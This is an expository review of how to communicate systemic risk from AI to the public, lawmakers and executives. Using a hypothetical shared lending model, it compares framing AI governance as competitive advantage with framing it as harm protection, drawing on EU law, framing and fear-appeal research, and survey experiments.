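# Communicating Systemic Risk from AI to Non-Specialists: Governance Framed as Competitive Advantage or as Protection from Harm

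## What systemic risk from AI is, and what it means to frame it

Systemic risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the risk of large-scale harm that arises from interactions among many AI systems, firms and institutions, not from one failure alone. The idea comes from finance, where one bank's collapse can bring down others that did nothing wrong. People who want governments to act on this risk have to explain it to voters, lawmakers and company executives, few of whom study AI. They can present AI governance (the laws, standards and tests that constrain how firms build and use AI) as a source of competitive advantage or as protection from harm.

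A frame is the aspect of an issue that a message emphasizes, and so what the audience takes the issue to be about. An advantage frame presents governance as a way for a firm or country to gain a competitive edge, while a risk frame presents it as a way to prevent harm. The wording of the proposed rule can be identical under both.

### What counts as systemic

The European Union's definition of systemic risk has legal force. Article 3(65) of the EU AI Act, the Union's main law on AI, covers risks specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, which can do many tasks and which other firms build into their products. Such a risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, through the model's reach or harm to things like public health, security or fundamental rights. It must also be able to spread at scale along the chain of firms that build on the model. Under Article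 51, the law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its developer used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps) to train it.

Uuk and colleagues (2024) started from that definition in *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* but ended up covering a wider range of risks. They searched academic databases, kept 86 of the 1,781 documents they found, and sorted what those documents describe into 13 categories of risk and 50 sources of risk. The categories include loss of control, damage to democracy and warfare, as well as pollution and harm to animals, which have no obvious connection to a market. Many of the sources have little to do with how advanced a model is. One is "algorithmic monoculture", the dominance of a few models, which leaves nothing different to fall back on when one fails. Uuk and colleagues did not judge how plausible any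 of the risks are, and many of the 86 documents had not been peer reviewed, so the list shows which risks academics worry about but not how likely they are.

So the Act ties systemic risk to the most capable models and to the EU market, and the taxonomy in practice does neither. But as Uuk and colleagues themselves point out, both use "systemic" to mean roughly "large enough to affect a whole society". In finance, the word describes how the harm happens, through connections that let one failure cause others. The Act comes closest to this meaning in one line of Recital 110, part of its explanatory preamble, about a single event that sets off a chain reaction across a city or a whole field of activity.

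Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, think the Act gets this wrong. On the reading they believe prevails, a risk is systemic only if it is markedly greater in the most advanced models than in the rest, so a danger that is just as great in older models doesn't qualify, however severe it is. The code of practice that accompanies the Act narrows the definition further by specifying four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber attack; and harmful manipulation. Hacker and colleagues would rather ask how far a harm reaches, whether it exceeds the sum of the individual injuries, whether anyone can reverse it, and whether it can cascade in ways that are hard to predict. These criteria are much closer to the financial sense of systemic risk, which gives communicators trouble because a harm with no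 single culprit is harder to describe than one that is simply large.

### Lenders that share a model

In a hypothetical case, many lenders use the same AI model to decide who gets a loan. If the model has an error, such as a tendency to misread the income of self-employed people, all of these lenders make the same mistake in the same week.

Sharing a model makes it more likely that every lender will refuse the same sound applicant. Suppose each of three lenders wrongly refuses one sound applicant in 20, for unrelated reasons. The chance that all three refuse the same sound applicant is one in 20 × 20 × 20, or one in 8,000. If they all use one model and feed it the same data, the chance is one in 20. Each lender is still as accurate as before, so an auditor who checked them one at a time would find no change.

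Hacker and colleagues call this pattern "single-model" systemic risk, and they mention lending, hiring and content moderation as areas where one model's biased outputs could spread. They distinguish it from "multi-model" systemic risk, in which different models fail together because their developers trained them on similar data. The lending case would probably still fall outside the Act's definition, because a credit-scoring model is usually built for one task and need not be near the frontier.

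The rule that goes with this case would require a stress test for widely shared models. In a stress test, a supervisor works out how financial firms would fare under severe hypothetical conditions. Here the supervisor would test the shared model on a simulated recession and on deliberately faulty data, and look at what all the lenders using it would do at once.

British regulators have planned or considered tests similar to this proposal, but none, as described, tests a credit model that many lenders share. The Treasury Committee's *Artificial intelligence in financial services* (2026), a report by members of the House of Commons, called for AI-specific stress tests, according to MoneyAge's *Treasury Committee warns current approach to AI risks ‘serious harm’*. In April the Bank of England rejected the committee's description of its approach as "wait and see". It was already working on simulations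 of AI trading agents that might all buy or sell together, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services* (2026). In October, Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026) reported that AI turmoil was one option for the Bank's next system-wide exercise, but that officials had not yet decided. In November the Bank confirmed that its 2027 resilience test would include a scenario about the most capable AI models, which Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026) describes as covering cyber incidents and interrupted services.

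People confuse systemic risk with product failure and with malfunction, and the case helps to separate them. If one lender's app crashes, or its own model wrongly refuses a customer, that is a product failure, and the customer can complain, go to another lender or sue. Going to another lender doesn't help if it uses the same model. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes systemic risks as arising even when every AI system works exactly as its designers intended. For example, if lenders' models all correctly detect a downturn and the lenders all stop lending on the same day, they could deepen the downturn without anyone having made an error.

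Extinction risk is the risk that AI leads to the death of everyone. It is defined by its outcome, while systemic risk, in the financial sense, is defined by its cause, so a risk can be both. Uuk and colleagues include "extinction risk" in their search terms and list rogue AI under their "control" category. But the lending case does not threaten extinction, and a rogue AI that killed everyone by itself would not be a systemic risk in the financial sense. The difference matters because researchers have mostly tested messages about extinction, jobs, children or bias, and people's reactions to those are at best an indirect guide to how they would react to messages about a faulty credit model.

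Systemic risks also differ in timing. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) separates those that bring sudden catastrophe from those that do damage gradually, and Uuk and colleagues think the gradual kind is more common, closer to climate change than to an accident. In the lending case, credit might stop within a week, or one group of borrowers might find loans a little harder to get every year for a decade, with no single event for a newspaper to report.

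### Two questions about a message

A message about AI governance can be favourable or unfavourable about the technology, and either kind can present governance as an advantage or as protection. People often assume instead that anyone who likes AI will talk about advantage and anyone who fears it will talk about harm. The lending case allows all four combinations. In the versions below, the first sentence sets the attitude to AI and the last sets the frame, while the middle sentence and the proposed rule stay the same.

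| | Advantage frame | Risk frame |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable to AI | With AI, lenders can approve good borrowers whom older methods missed. Many lenders now share one model. A stress test for shared models would make our country the first choice for lenders and investors. | With AI, lenders can approve good borrowers whom older methods missed. Many lenders now share one model. A stress test for shared models would keep one error from cutting off credit everywhere at once. |
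| Unfavourable to AI | With AI, lenders are turning away good borrowers whom older methods approved. Many lenders now share one model. A stress test for shared models would make our country the first choice for lenders and investors. | With AI, lenders are turning away good borrowers whom older methods approved. Many lenders now share one model. A stress test for shared models would keep one error from cutting off credit everywhere at once. |

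Real speakers use the mixed combinations. Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, said in September 2026 that the challenge was "not whether to embrace AI" but how society could keep the capacity to govern it (LBC, *AI hacking incidents heighten risks to financial security, Bank of England warns*). His message supports the technology and presents governance as protection, which puts it in the top right of the table.

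Two more terms describe only how a message begins. An opportunity-led message opens with a possible gain, from AI or from governing it, and a threat-led message opens with what can go wrong. The bottom-left message is threat-led but ends with an advantage. A study that compares "positive" with "negative" messages may therefore have varied the attitude to AI, the frame, or both. Its result is evidence about the frame only if the frame is what changed.

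The separation is easier to make in logic than in wording. Any risk frame has to name something to guard against. In the table this is an AI error, so the top-right message sounds less favourable to AI than the top-left one, even though they open identically. A careful researcher would ask readers to rate how favourable each message sounds before drawing conclusions about the frame.

### Whose advantage

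The advantage messages in the table describe a benefit to a country. A version for firms would instead end, "Lenders that pass a stress test will win customers from lenders that have not." The two claims need different evidence. The national claim depends on whether investors and foreign lenders prefer a place that tests its models. The claim about firms depends on customers noticing the test and on some rivals not having passed it, so a compulsory test that every lender passes gives none of them an edge.

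Both differ from advantage gained through AI itself. MoneyAge quoted Meg Hillier, who chairs the Treasury Committee, on firms eager to "gain an edge by embracing new technology" in a sector that competes globally. She was referring to an advantage for firms and an advantage for the country, and neither comes from governance. The Bank of England came closer to an advantage frame in its April reply, which named competitiveness and growth as aims of responsible AI adoption, alongside the integrity of the financial system.

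### Showing the causes or stating the conclusion

All four messages in the table are conclusion-led, meaning that they state the risk or the demand without the chain of causes behind it. A systems explanation shows the audience step by step how causes lead to a harm. In the lending case, it would explain how the shared model leads to simultaneous refusals, and how those refusals lead to businesses losing customers. Either approach can use either frame. For example, an advocate could explain the whole chain and then argue that the first country to break it will attract investment.

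### What studies measure

Researchers who test messages look at several outcomes, and it is easy to read a result on one as a result on another. In the lending case they would be:

- Understanding: whether a person can explain why ten lenders with one model are more fragile than ten lenders with ten.
- Concern: how worried the person is about it.
- Policy support: whether the person favours the stress test.
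- Salience: how high the issue ranks among the problems the person thinks important.
- Action: whether the person signs, donates, writes to a representative, or, in the case of an executive, pays for a test.

A gain on one of these need not bring a gain on the next. Someone who learns how the shared model causes harm may become less worried if they had imagined something worse. A worried person may still oppose the stress test because they lack efficacy, the belief that a proposed response would work and that people can bring it about. Expressing support commits a respondent to nothing, so a person can favour the test and still rank it thirtieth, behind rent and hospital waiting lists. Because salience is a ranking, it can fall when food prices rise, even if nobody's opinion of AI has changed. People also sometimes act on low-ranked issues because a friend asked them to.

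The British financial sector shows the gap between concern about AI and support for regulating it. Business Quarter reported that, in research by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, 88% of responding firms expected the cyber capabilities of frontier AI to have a moderate or high impact on their risks within two years. The figure does not measure how many of them would welcome a new rule. Bailey is plainly concerned and wants testing, but in an article quoted in The Straits Times' *AI valuations could see ‘sharper correction’, Bank of England warns*, he wrote that regulation was not "the right place to start". A survey would count him as a supporter if it asked about testing AI, but not if it asked about regulating it.

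Most of the evidence on messages comes from survey experiments, which show randomly assigned messages to respondents and compare their answers. Because assignment is random, the groups should be alike on average in age, politics and everything else, so a large enough difference in their answers can be attributed to the message. The smaller the sample, the larger that difference must be. Suppose 2,000 people each read one of the four lending messages, 500 per message, and support for the stress test is 62% after one and 57% after another. The margin of error on that 5-point gap is about 6 points, so the gap could be due to chance. If the same percentages held for the two risk messages combined and the two advantage messages combined, with 1,000 readers on each side, the margin would shrink to about 4 points and the gap would probably be real. Even then, the result would concern answers given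 minutes after respondents read a message they had not sought out.

A field experiment randomly assigns messages in a real setting and records what people do. An advocacy group might send half the members of a legislature the advantage message and half the risk message, then count who agrees to a meeting. This measures action directly but does little to explain why one message did better. A legislature may also have only a few hundred members, so the experiment can easily miss a modest effect.

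The three audiences differ in what they can do about the shared model. Members of the public can vote, complain and join campaigns, and researchers can survey thousands of them. Lawmakers can make the stress test compulsory, but they must weigh it against everything else their voters want. Executives can test a model before any law requires it, or lobby against such a law. A message that raises concern among voters might have no effect on an executive who already expects trouble from AI and wants to know what the test will cost.

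## What psychology and communication research predict

Advice on how to talk about AI draws on older psychological research into how people respond to gains, losses and threats. Most of that research concerns health topics such as vaccines, smoking and cancer screening, and its predictions about AI governance still need to be tested.

### Gains and losses

Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked students to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease expected to kill 600 people. One group chose between two programmes described in terms of lives saved. Program A would save 200 people for certain, while Program B had a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose the certain option. Another group chose between two programmes described in terms of deaths. Under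 Program C, 400 people would die, while under Program D there was a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that all 600 would. Only 22% of this group chose the certain option.

Saving 200 people out of 600 is the same outcome as letting 400 die, so the two groups faced the same choice. Tversky and Kahneman explain the reversal with prospect theory, which holds that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and that each additional life saved or lost counts for a little less than the one before. Saving 200 people therefore feels more than a third as good as saving 600, which makes the certain option attractive. Likewise, 400 deaths feel more than two-thirds as bad as 600, which makes the gamble attractive.

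The theory also holds that people react more strongly to a loss than to a gain of the same size. The disease problem doesn't show that a warning about AI will persuade people more than a promise, because talk of deaths pushed people toward the gamble, and regulation is usually the cautious option. Someone who applied the result literally might expect talk of losses to make regulation less popular.

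A bigger difficulty is that messages about AI governance differ in content as well as wording. The two descriptions of the disease programmes give the same outcomes, so a reader can work out one from the other. But suppose one message claims that a stress test for shared lending models would attract investors, and another claims that it would keep one error from cutting off credit everywhere. Either claim could be true without the other. If the second message persuades more people, that may be because they care more about credit than about investors, or find the claim easier to believe, rather than because of its framing.

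Nor does "risk frame" mean the same as "loss frame". In persuasion research, a gain-framed message stresses the advantages of doing what the speaker recommends, and a loss-framed message stresses the disadvantages of not doing it. Both the advantage frame and the risk frame can take either wording:

- Advantage frame, gain wording: With a stress test, investors will come here.
- Advantage frame, loss wording: Without a stress test, investors will go elsewhere.
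- Risk frame, gain wording: With a stress test, people will still get loans when a shared model fails.
- Risk frame, loss wording: Without a stress test, people will lose access to loans when a shared model fails.

Even when only the wording changes, the effect is tiny. *The relative persuasiveness of gain-framed and loss-framed messages* (O'Keefe and Jensen, 2009) pooled 53 studies, with 9,145 participants, of messages urging people to get checked for disease. Loss-framed messages were more persuasive, with a correlation of 0.04. If about half of all readers are persuaded, that means roughly 52% with a loss frame and 48% with a gain frame. For messages about preventing disease, gain frames have an advantage of 0.03 across 93 studies, most of which seems to come from messages about dental hygiene. For vaccination, *The relative persuasiveness of gain- and loss-framed messages for promoting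 vaccination* (2012) covers 32 comparisons with 11,814 participants and reports no significant difference.

Psychologists had expected a larger effect from framing. They reasoned that a check-up feels risky because it might reveal an illness, and that talk of losses makes people more willing to take risks. Rothman, who had helped develop this idea, and two colleagues responded to the figures on prevention by arguing that newer approaches to framing looked promising (Rothman, 2007). They may be right, since an average near zero can result from larger effects in opposite directions for different people. But advocates can't use those effects unless they can tell which people respond to which framing.

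### Fear and efficacy

A fear appeal describes a danger and recommends a way to avoid it, so most threat-led messages about AI are fear appeals of a kind. Several theories hold that a frightened person's response depends on efficacy, which is their belief that the remedy works and that they can carry it out. People with that belief act on the danger. Others may deal with the fear instead, by looking away or deciding that the speaker is exaggerating. In the lending case, a message could build efficacy by explaining how a stress test would expose a faulty model and by giving the date of a public consultation.

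*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) pooled 248 samples with 27,372 participants. On a combined measure of attitudes, intentions and behaviour, people who saw the more frightening message were on average 0.29 standard deviations closer to its recommendation than the comparison group. The average person who saw that message therefore scored higher than about 61% of the comparison group. The effect was 0.43 when the message included a statement about efficacy and 0.21 when it did not. Making a moderately frightening message more frightening did not increase the effect, although only 21 samples tested this.

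Tannenbaum and colleagues found no condition in which fear appeals backfired on average. Their critics disagree, partly over which studies count. In *Threatening communication*, Peters, Ruiter and Kok (2013) included only experiments that varied threat and efficacy independently and measured behaviour. In the six studies that qualified, threat had an effect (0.31 standard deviations) only when efficacy was high. In *Ignoring theory and misinterpreting evidence*, Kok, Peters and colleagues (2018) concluded that the evidence does not support any positive effects of fear appeals. White and Albarracín (2018) replied in *Investigating Belief Falsehood* that fear appeals do change behaviour in laboratory experiments.

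Both sides accept that threats do little to persuade people who doubt that they can act, but they disagree about whether the threats simply fail or backfire. Tannenbaum and colleagues recorded whether a message contained an efficacy statement, whereas Kok and colleagues care about whether the audience feels able to act. A smoker may already know that quitting works, even if a leaflet doesn't say so. A message with no efficacy statement can therefore still succeed with an audience that already believes it can act effectively, and the positive average of 0.21 doesn't rule out backfire among people who feel helpless.

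This point matters most for AI because the studies mostly asked people to protect themselves, such as by getting vaccinated or wearing a bicycle helmet, and individuals have no comparable protection against a faulty credit model. A voter has to believe that a law would work, that the legislature might pass it, and that one more letter would help. Of the 248 samples, 202 concerned health and only 13 fell under environment or society, where the average effect was 0.24 with a wide margin of error (0.02 to 0.45). Expecting a larger effect from a warning about AI would be optimistic, and a warning that offers no remedy may well have a smaller one.

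### Why extinction messages might fail

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that warnings about human extinction cannot mobilise the public. They name three psychological barriers: people avoid thinking about death, misjudge exponential growth, and engage poorly with dangers unconnected to their own lives. Extinction came last in the team's own test of messages, but the result doesn't show why, and the evidence for the three barriers is uneven.

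The claim about death rests on terror management theory, which holds that reminders of mortality make people defend their self-esteem and their existing view of the world. In a classic 1994 study, American students who had written about their own death showed a stronger preference for an author who praised the United States over one who criticised it. *Many Labs 4* (Klein et al., 2022) repeated that experiment in 17 laboratories with 1,550 participants and could not reproduce the effect, with or without advice from the original researchers. The paper concluded that the original result was a false positive, or that it depends on conditions that nobody fully understands or that no longer exist. Even if the effect is real, defending one's country after thinking about death is different from ignoring a warning.

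Research on fear appeals offers a more direct test, because 89 of the samples in Tannenbaum and colleagues' review used messages that mentioned death. Those messages still worked on average. Measured on the same day, the effect was 0.16 with the word "death" and 0.34 without it. Tannenbaum and colleagues treat these as equal because the margins of error overlap, but they overlap only barely, so mentioning death may still weaken the immediate response. More than two weeks later, the effects were 0.35 and 0.46, which is no sign that people had shut the message out.

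Two of Trippenbach and colleagues' own examples also count against mortality avoidance, because people responded to subjects that involved death. They credit *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, with changing public opinion, and they report that searches for "AI regulation" rose from almost nothing when the press covered suicides linked to chatbots in August 2025. They say the film succeeded because many viewers remembered bombed cities, and that people responded to the suicides because any parent can imagine losing a child. Both explanations rely on personal reference and leave little for mortality avoidance to explain.

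Exponential growth bias is much better established. If something doubles every four months, it will be 512 times as large after three years. A person who sees it go from 1 to 2 in the first four months, and expects it to keep adding 1, will predict 10. Trippenbach and colleagues cite evidence that even highly educated people who know about the bias make this mistake, and think it makes scenarios of fast AI development feel unrealistic, especially those in which AI systems help to build better AI systems. But *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases* (Schonger and Sele, 2020) found that people made smaller mistakes when they read how long cases took to double instead of a daily growth rate.

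The bias also matters only for some arguments. People need to grasp exponential growth to see why a slow start might leave little time to regulate, but not to see why ten lenders using the same model can all refuse the same borrower.

Personal reference has the strongest case as a barrier, though Trippenbach and colleagues support it with the wrong literature. They cite the self-reference effect, in which people remember information better when they relate it to themselves, but better recall need not lead to signing a petition. Tannenbaum and colleagues provide more relevant evidence, distinguishing messages that stressed the severity of a harm from those that stressed the recipient's own risk of suffering it. Severity alone changed attitudes and intentions but had no clear effect on behaviour, whereas messages about personal risk changed both intentions and behaviour. The estimate for behaviour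 is imprecise, and most of the harms were illnesses that affect one person at a time.

This barrier could be higher for systemic risk than for extinction, because everyone knows that extinction would include them, while a borrower refused by several lenders may never learn that the lenders use the same model. The remedy is to describe the harm as the borrower experiences it, as one refusal after another, and that works equally well for a harm that kills nobody.

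Extinction warnings may also get a weak response for the simpler reason that they give people nothing to do. Trippenbach and colleagues report that about 60% of people in various polls say they are concerned about losing control of AI, so the warning has reached many people, but concern has not turned into action. The slogan "if anyone builds it, everyone dies", which Trippenbach and colleagues quote as an example of a message that triggers people's defences, also suggests no action to take. An experiment could test whether defensiveness or the lack of a remedy explains the weak response by adding a credible remedy to the warning while still mentioning the deaths.

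### The climate precedent

Climate campaigners have already had to choose between emphasizing threat and emphasizing opportunity. Some shifted from warning of catastrophe to promoting co-benefits, which are gains from climate policy other than a more stable climate, such as new industries or cleaner air. Framing AI governance as a competitive advantage is a similar shift.

The encouraging results come from Bain and colleagues. In *Promoting pro-environmental action in climate change deniers* (2012), people who doubted climate change expressed stronger intentions to act if they read that action would make society more considerate or advance the economy and technology than if they read about avoiding climate risks. In *Co-benefits of addressing climate change can motivate action around the world* (2016), a survey in 24 countries, people who expected such benefits were more willing to act, whether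 or not they thought climate change was important.

In *Simple reframing unlikely to boost public support for climate policy*, Bernauer and McGrath (2016) randomly gave Americans one of four reasons for cutting emissions: climate risk (the usual reason), economic benefits, stronger communities, or better health. The other three reasons did not raise support for climate policy.

These findings can all be right. The 24-country survey shows that people who believe in co-benefits are more willing to act, but they may hold that belief because they already like climate policy. A paragraph in a questionnaire may also be too weak to create a belief that someone lacks. The 2012 experiment varied what people read, but its participants were doubters, for whom a warning about climate risk was an especially poor argument. The closest equivalent for AI would be an audience that dismisses systemic risk.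 For the general public, Bernauer and McGrath's null result is the better guide, and it gives little reason to expect much from framing governance as a national advantage.

Hope can also make a problem seem less urgent. *Stories of Policy Success and Failure* (Thorson and Pralle, 2024) reviews several climate studies. In one, an optimistic message about progress on emissions did not increase political engagement and reduced people's sense of threat. In another, worry predicted support for climate policy better than hope did. Thorson and Pralle suspect that stories of failure raise alarm but weaken trust that government can fix anything, while stories of success do the reverse.

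Their own pilot supports only half of this. They showed 398 Americans a news article describing an existing policy on education, child health or the environment as a success or a failure. Those who read about a failure trusted government less to handle the issue, by 0.45 points on a five-point scale. But the two groups did not differ in how important they rated the issue or how willing they were to help an organisation working on it. With about 200 people in each group, the sample could have been too small to detect a small difference. The pilot also tested reports of how existing policies had performed, which is not quite the same as promising gains from a new one.

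The climate precedent is also imperfect because its side benefit is less disputed. Someone who doubts climate change can still want clean air, and few people dispute that burning less coal provides it. People do dispute whether AI rules attract customers or investors, so advocates who use an advantage frame may have to convince people of that benefit before they can use it to persuade them of anything else.

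### When opponents answer

Most framing experiments show each participant only one message, but in politics opponents reply. Trippenbach and colleagues point to the technology industry's lobbying in the United States and to new political committees to elect legislators who oppose AI regulation, so advocates of AI rules should expect well-funded opposition.

A frame works largely by bringing one consideration to mind while the reader is forming an opinion. An opposing message brings up another, and the reader has to weigh the two, often by falling back on values or party loyalty. Suppose 50% of people support the stress test with no message, 58% after a message in favour and 42% after one against. If the two messages are equally convincing, people who read both may end up near 50%. An experiment that tested only the favourable message would show an eight-point gain that wouldn't appear in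 a real campaign, where people hear both sides.

A frame can still influence people after they hear an opposing one. Chong and Druckman (2007), in *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies*, tested competing arguments on issues that included a plan to limit urban growth. Arguments that people found strong influenced opinion more than weak ones, even when people heard the weak ones more often. Repeating a weak argument is therefore a poor substitute for making one that holds up against its rival.

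The advantage frame may be especially vulnerable to opposing messages. A common objection to AI rules is that they drive business abroad. This directly contradicts a message that promises investment, and most voters cannot judge who is right. The same objection does not rebut a message about protecting borrowers, because a person can accept that rules reduce investment somewhat and still want them. Opponents can also attack the risk frame by calling the harm speculative, and they will find that easier where nothing has yet gone wrong.

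### Predictions

Researchers could test the following predictions with the lending messages. Some come straight from the evidence above, and others are inferences from it.

- If a message switches between gain and loss wording while its content stays the same, support for the stress test will change by only a few points. A ten-point gap that recurred in a second large sample would refute this.
- A risk frame will win more support and more action if it explains how the test would catch a faulty model and what the reader can do to bring the test about. The prediction fails if a large experiment finds that this explanation, once readers believe it, makes no difference.
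- Among people who doubt that any rule would work, a warning without a remedy will leave willingness to act lower than no message at all. Kok and colleagues' view allows for this, while Tannenbaum and colleagues found no sign of it in their averages. If those people act as much as the group that read nothing, or more, the backfire theory is wrong about them.
- A message that follows one borrower from refusal to refusal will produce more action than one that describes the lending system as a whole. Equal results would mean that personal reference matters less for systemic risk than for illness.
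- Compared with a risk frame, an advantage frame will leave people more confident that government can cope with AI but less inclined to treat it as urgent. If it raises both confidence and salience, the supposed trade-off does not apply to AI governance.
- Both frames will lose ground when readers also see an opponent's reply, and the advantage frame will lose more if the reply is that rules drive business away. It would count against this if the advantage frame kept as much of its original effect as the risk frame did.

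## Survey experiments on hopeful, favourable and threatening messages

Researchers have begun to test messages about AI itself, mostly by giving people a short text and asking for their opinions straight afterwards. Many of the texts come in a "positive" and a "negative" version, which can differ in whether AI looks good or bad, or in whether rules for AI look promising or futile. A message that praises AI may reduce demand for rules because readers see less need for them, while a message that praises the rules should increase it. Most experiments so far have varied how good AI looks, not how promising the rules look.

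### Good and bad news about AI

Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, tested how 2,142 Americans responded to favourable and unfavourable messages about AI. A control group read nothing, and everyone else read one paragraph. The favourable paragraph said that AI could cut energy use in American buildings by about 8% by 2050, or by 40% if combined with efficiency policies and low-carbon power. The unfavourable one warned that putting AI into every Google search would use as much electricity in a year as Ireland does. Half the readers of each paragraph saw its claims attributed to scientists and half to a news article, but the attribution made almost no difference.

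Both paragraphs strongly affected what people thought of AI. On a scale from −100 to 100, the control group rated AI's effect on the environment 8.5 on average. The favourable paragraph raised that rating by 20.5 points, and the unfavourable one lowered it by 29.4.

Support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies changed much less. It averaged 41.7 in the control group on the same kind of scale, and the unfavourable paragraph raised it by 5.4 points. The favourable paragraph lowered it by 4.2 points. The abstract reports this fall as a finding, but it was not statistically significant. If the paragraph had no effect, chance alone would produce a fall at least that large about 7% of the time (one-sided p = 0.069). The evidence for the rise is only slightly stronger. It passes the usual 5% threshold on a one-sided test, which counts only changes in the predicted direction, but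 narrowly misses it on a two-sided test. The clearest result is the difference between the two paragraphs' readers, who ended up nearly 10 points apart, a gap that is very unlikely to be due to chance.

The largest effect on policy was a 15.4-point rise in support for government subsidies for AI-run heating and cooling among people who read the favourable paragraph. Brodeur and colleagues point out that the paragraph was about energy in buildings, so it led naturally to a subsidy for buildings. It also gave policy much of the credit for the larger savings, but these were energy policies, and nothing in the text suggested restraining AI companies.

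Some effects extended well beyond views on the environment. People who read about electricity use became 10.5 points more pessimistic about AI's effect on humanity and planned to use chatbots less. People who read about efficient buildings became more willing to pay for a chatbot subscription, although chatbots have little to do with heating. Brodeur and colleagues suspect that consumers group very different technologies together as "AI". If so, a message that opens by praising AI in lending may improve readers' opinion of AI in general, including the parts the speaker wants to regulate.

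An experiment in May 2024 with 3,165 Americans used longer texts and covered more subjects. One group read a mock news article on the benefits of AI for jobs, health care, public safety and education, and another read one on its dangers in the same areas. Both articles were about 400 words long. A control group read only a definition of AI. On seven-point scales, the favourable article raised support for developing AI by 0.24 points, and the unfavourable one lowered it by 0.67. The unfavourable article also raised the importance people gave to federal regulation by 0.21 points, while the favourable one had no significant effect on that question. The comparison with the control group is flawed because the researchers removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, but could not remove similarly hasty readers from the control group, which had no article to read.

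The bad news in both experiments changed people's view of AI more than the good news did, so the results don't establish that bad news creates demand for rules while good news doesn't reduce it. In Brodeur and colleagues' data, support for regulation moved by about a fifth of a point for each point that beliefs about AI and the environment moved, in either direction. The favourable news article changed beliefs about AI's effects half as much as the unfavourable one (0.40 points against 0.80). If support for regulation followed beliefs in the same proportion, the favourable article would have lowered it by about 0.1 points, too little for an experiment of that size to detect.

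An advocate who opens with the benefits of AI will therefore probably lose a little support for rules, unless the rest of the message restores it. The favourable texts in these experiments included nothing intended to do so. They correspond to the first sentence of a favourable lending message, without the stress test that follows.

### A politician's promise

Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, come closer to comparing advantage with protection. They surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and early November 2024. About 3,300 formed a control group, and the rest read a short statement about automation and AI by a fictitious politician.

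The optimistic statement predicted higher productivity and new jobs, and promised policies to promote AI and keep the country at "the cutting edge of technological progress". The pessimistic one predicted fewer jobs and lower wages, and promised to protect workers. A balanced statement called the effects uncertain and promised both kinds of policy. All of them ended with the same hope for an economy "as humane as it is advanced".

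Respondents then answered the question "Should politicians intervene on automation/AI?" In the control group, 64% said yes. The table shows how much each statement changed that share, in percentage points.

| | Optimistic | Balanced | Pessimistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | −5.7 | +2.8 | +6.3 |
| Germany | −2.4 | +0.3 | +2.7 |
| Italy | +0.4 | +8.5 | +10.8 |
| All three countries | −2.6 | +4.0 | +6.7 |

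The estimated effects on demand for intervention differ considerably between countries, although Battiston and colleagues describe their findings as similar across them. The optimistic statement clearly reduced demand only in the United States. In Germany, no statement had a statistically significant effect, so advocates there have little reason to rely on the cross-country average.

The optimistic and pessimistic statements differ both in how good they make AI look and in what they promise to do about it. Either difference could have caused the gap of about nine points between them, so the gap does not measure the effect of framing alone. The optimistic statement also does not frame governance as a competitive advantage, because the advantage it promises comes from AI rather than from governing AI.

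The question is also ambiguous, because subsidizing AI and restraining it are both interventions. Someone persuaded by the optimistic statement could reasonably answer yes because they want the government to promote AI, or no because they want it to stay out of the way. When respondents chose from a list of nine policies, support for constraints on large technology companies (stronger regulation or breaking them up) rose slightly after every statement, including the optimistic one, although some of the evidence is marginal. The optimistic statement therefore seems to have slightly reduced support for intervention in the abstract and, if anything, slightly increased support for one form of it. Perhaps reading anything about AI makes the options on a list seem more relevant.

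People responded mainly to statements that contradicted what they already thought. Before the experiment, Battiston and colleagues asked participants to describe in their own words how automation and AI were affecting jobs. The optimistic statement reduced demand for intervention only among people whose answers had been pessimistic. The pessimistic statement raised concern about job losses mostly among people who had been optimistic. A warning about AI may have little effect on people who are already worried, and pessimists outnumbered optimists in this sample by more than three to one.

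### Hope that the rules will work

An experiment with 1,200 Americans comes closest to varying how positively governance is presented. It used three articles, all warning that future AI might cause a catastrophe if bad actors misused it or people lost control of it. The fearful article covered only this danger, the hopeful one emphasized promising efforts to reduce it, and the mixed one moved from the danger to the efforts. A fourth group served as a control.

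The fearful article raised perceived risk the most, with 9% of its readers giving the risk from AI the highest possible rating, compared with 2% of the control group. It also produced the largest increase in support for a six-month pause on some AI development. All three articles raised support for a federal agency that would regulate AI roughly as the US Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. Support for the agency was highest after the hopeful article, but the differences among the articles were small enough to be due to chance.

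Readers of the hopeful article saw less danger than readers of the fearful one but were about as willing to support regulation. A likely reason is that they were more confident regulation would work, and people with that confidence were more likely to support it. Fear was also associated with support, which suggests that the hopeful article succeeded partly because it still conveyed the danger. However, the researcher did not randomly assign these beliefs and feelings, and someone who already favours regulation may be quicker to call it effective. The researcher, a master's student at the time, also warned that the study had tested too many things without firm hypotheses.

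This hopeful article raised support for regulation, while Brodeur and colleagues' paragraph on efficient buildings, if it had any effect, lowered it. Most people would call both "positive", and a campaign might file both under "opportunity", but the article expressed hope about people's ability to control AI, and the paragraph expressed hope about AI itself. In the lending case, a hopeful message about control would be "A stress test can find the faulty model before ten lenders rely on it", and one about AI would be "AI can find good borrowers whom banks used to miss". Readers who accept the message about control have more reason to want the test than those who accept only the one about AI.

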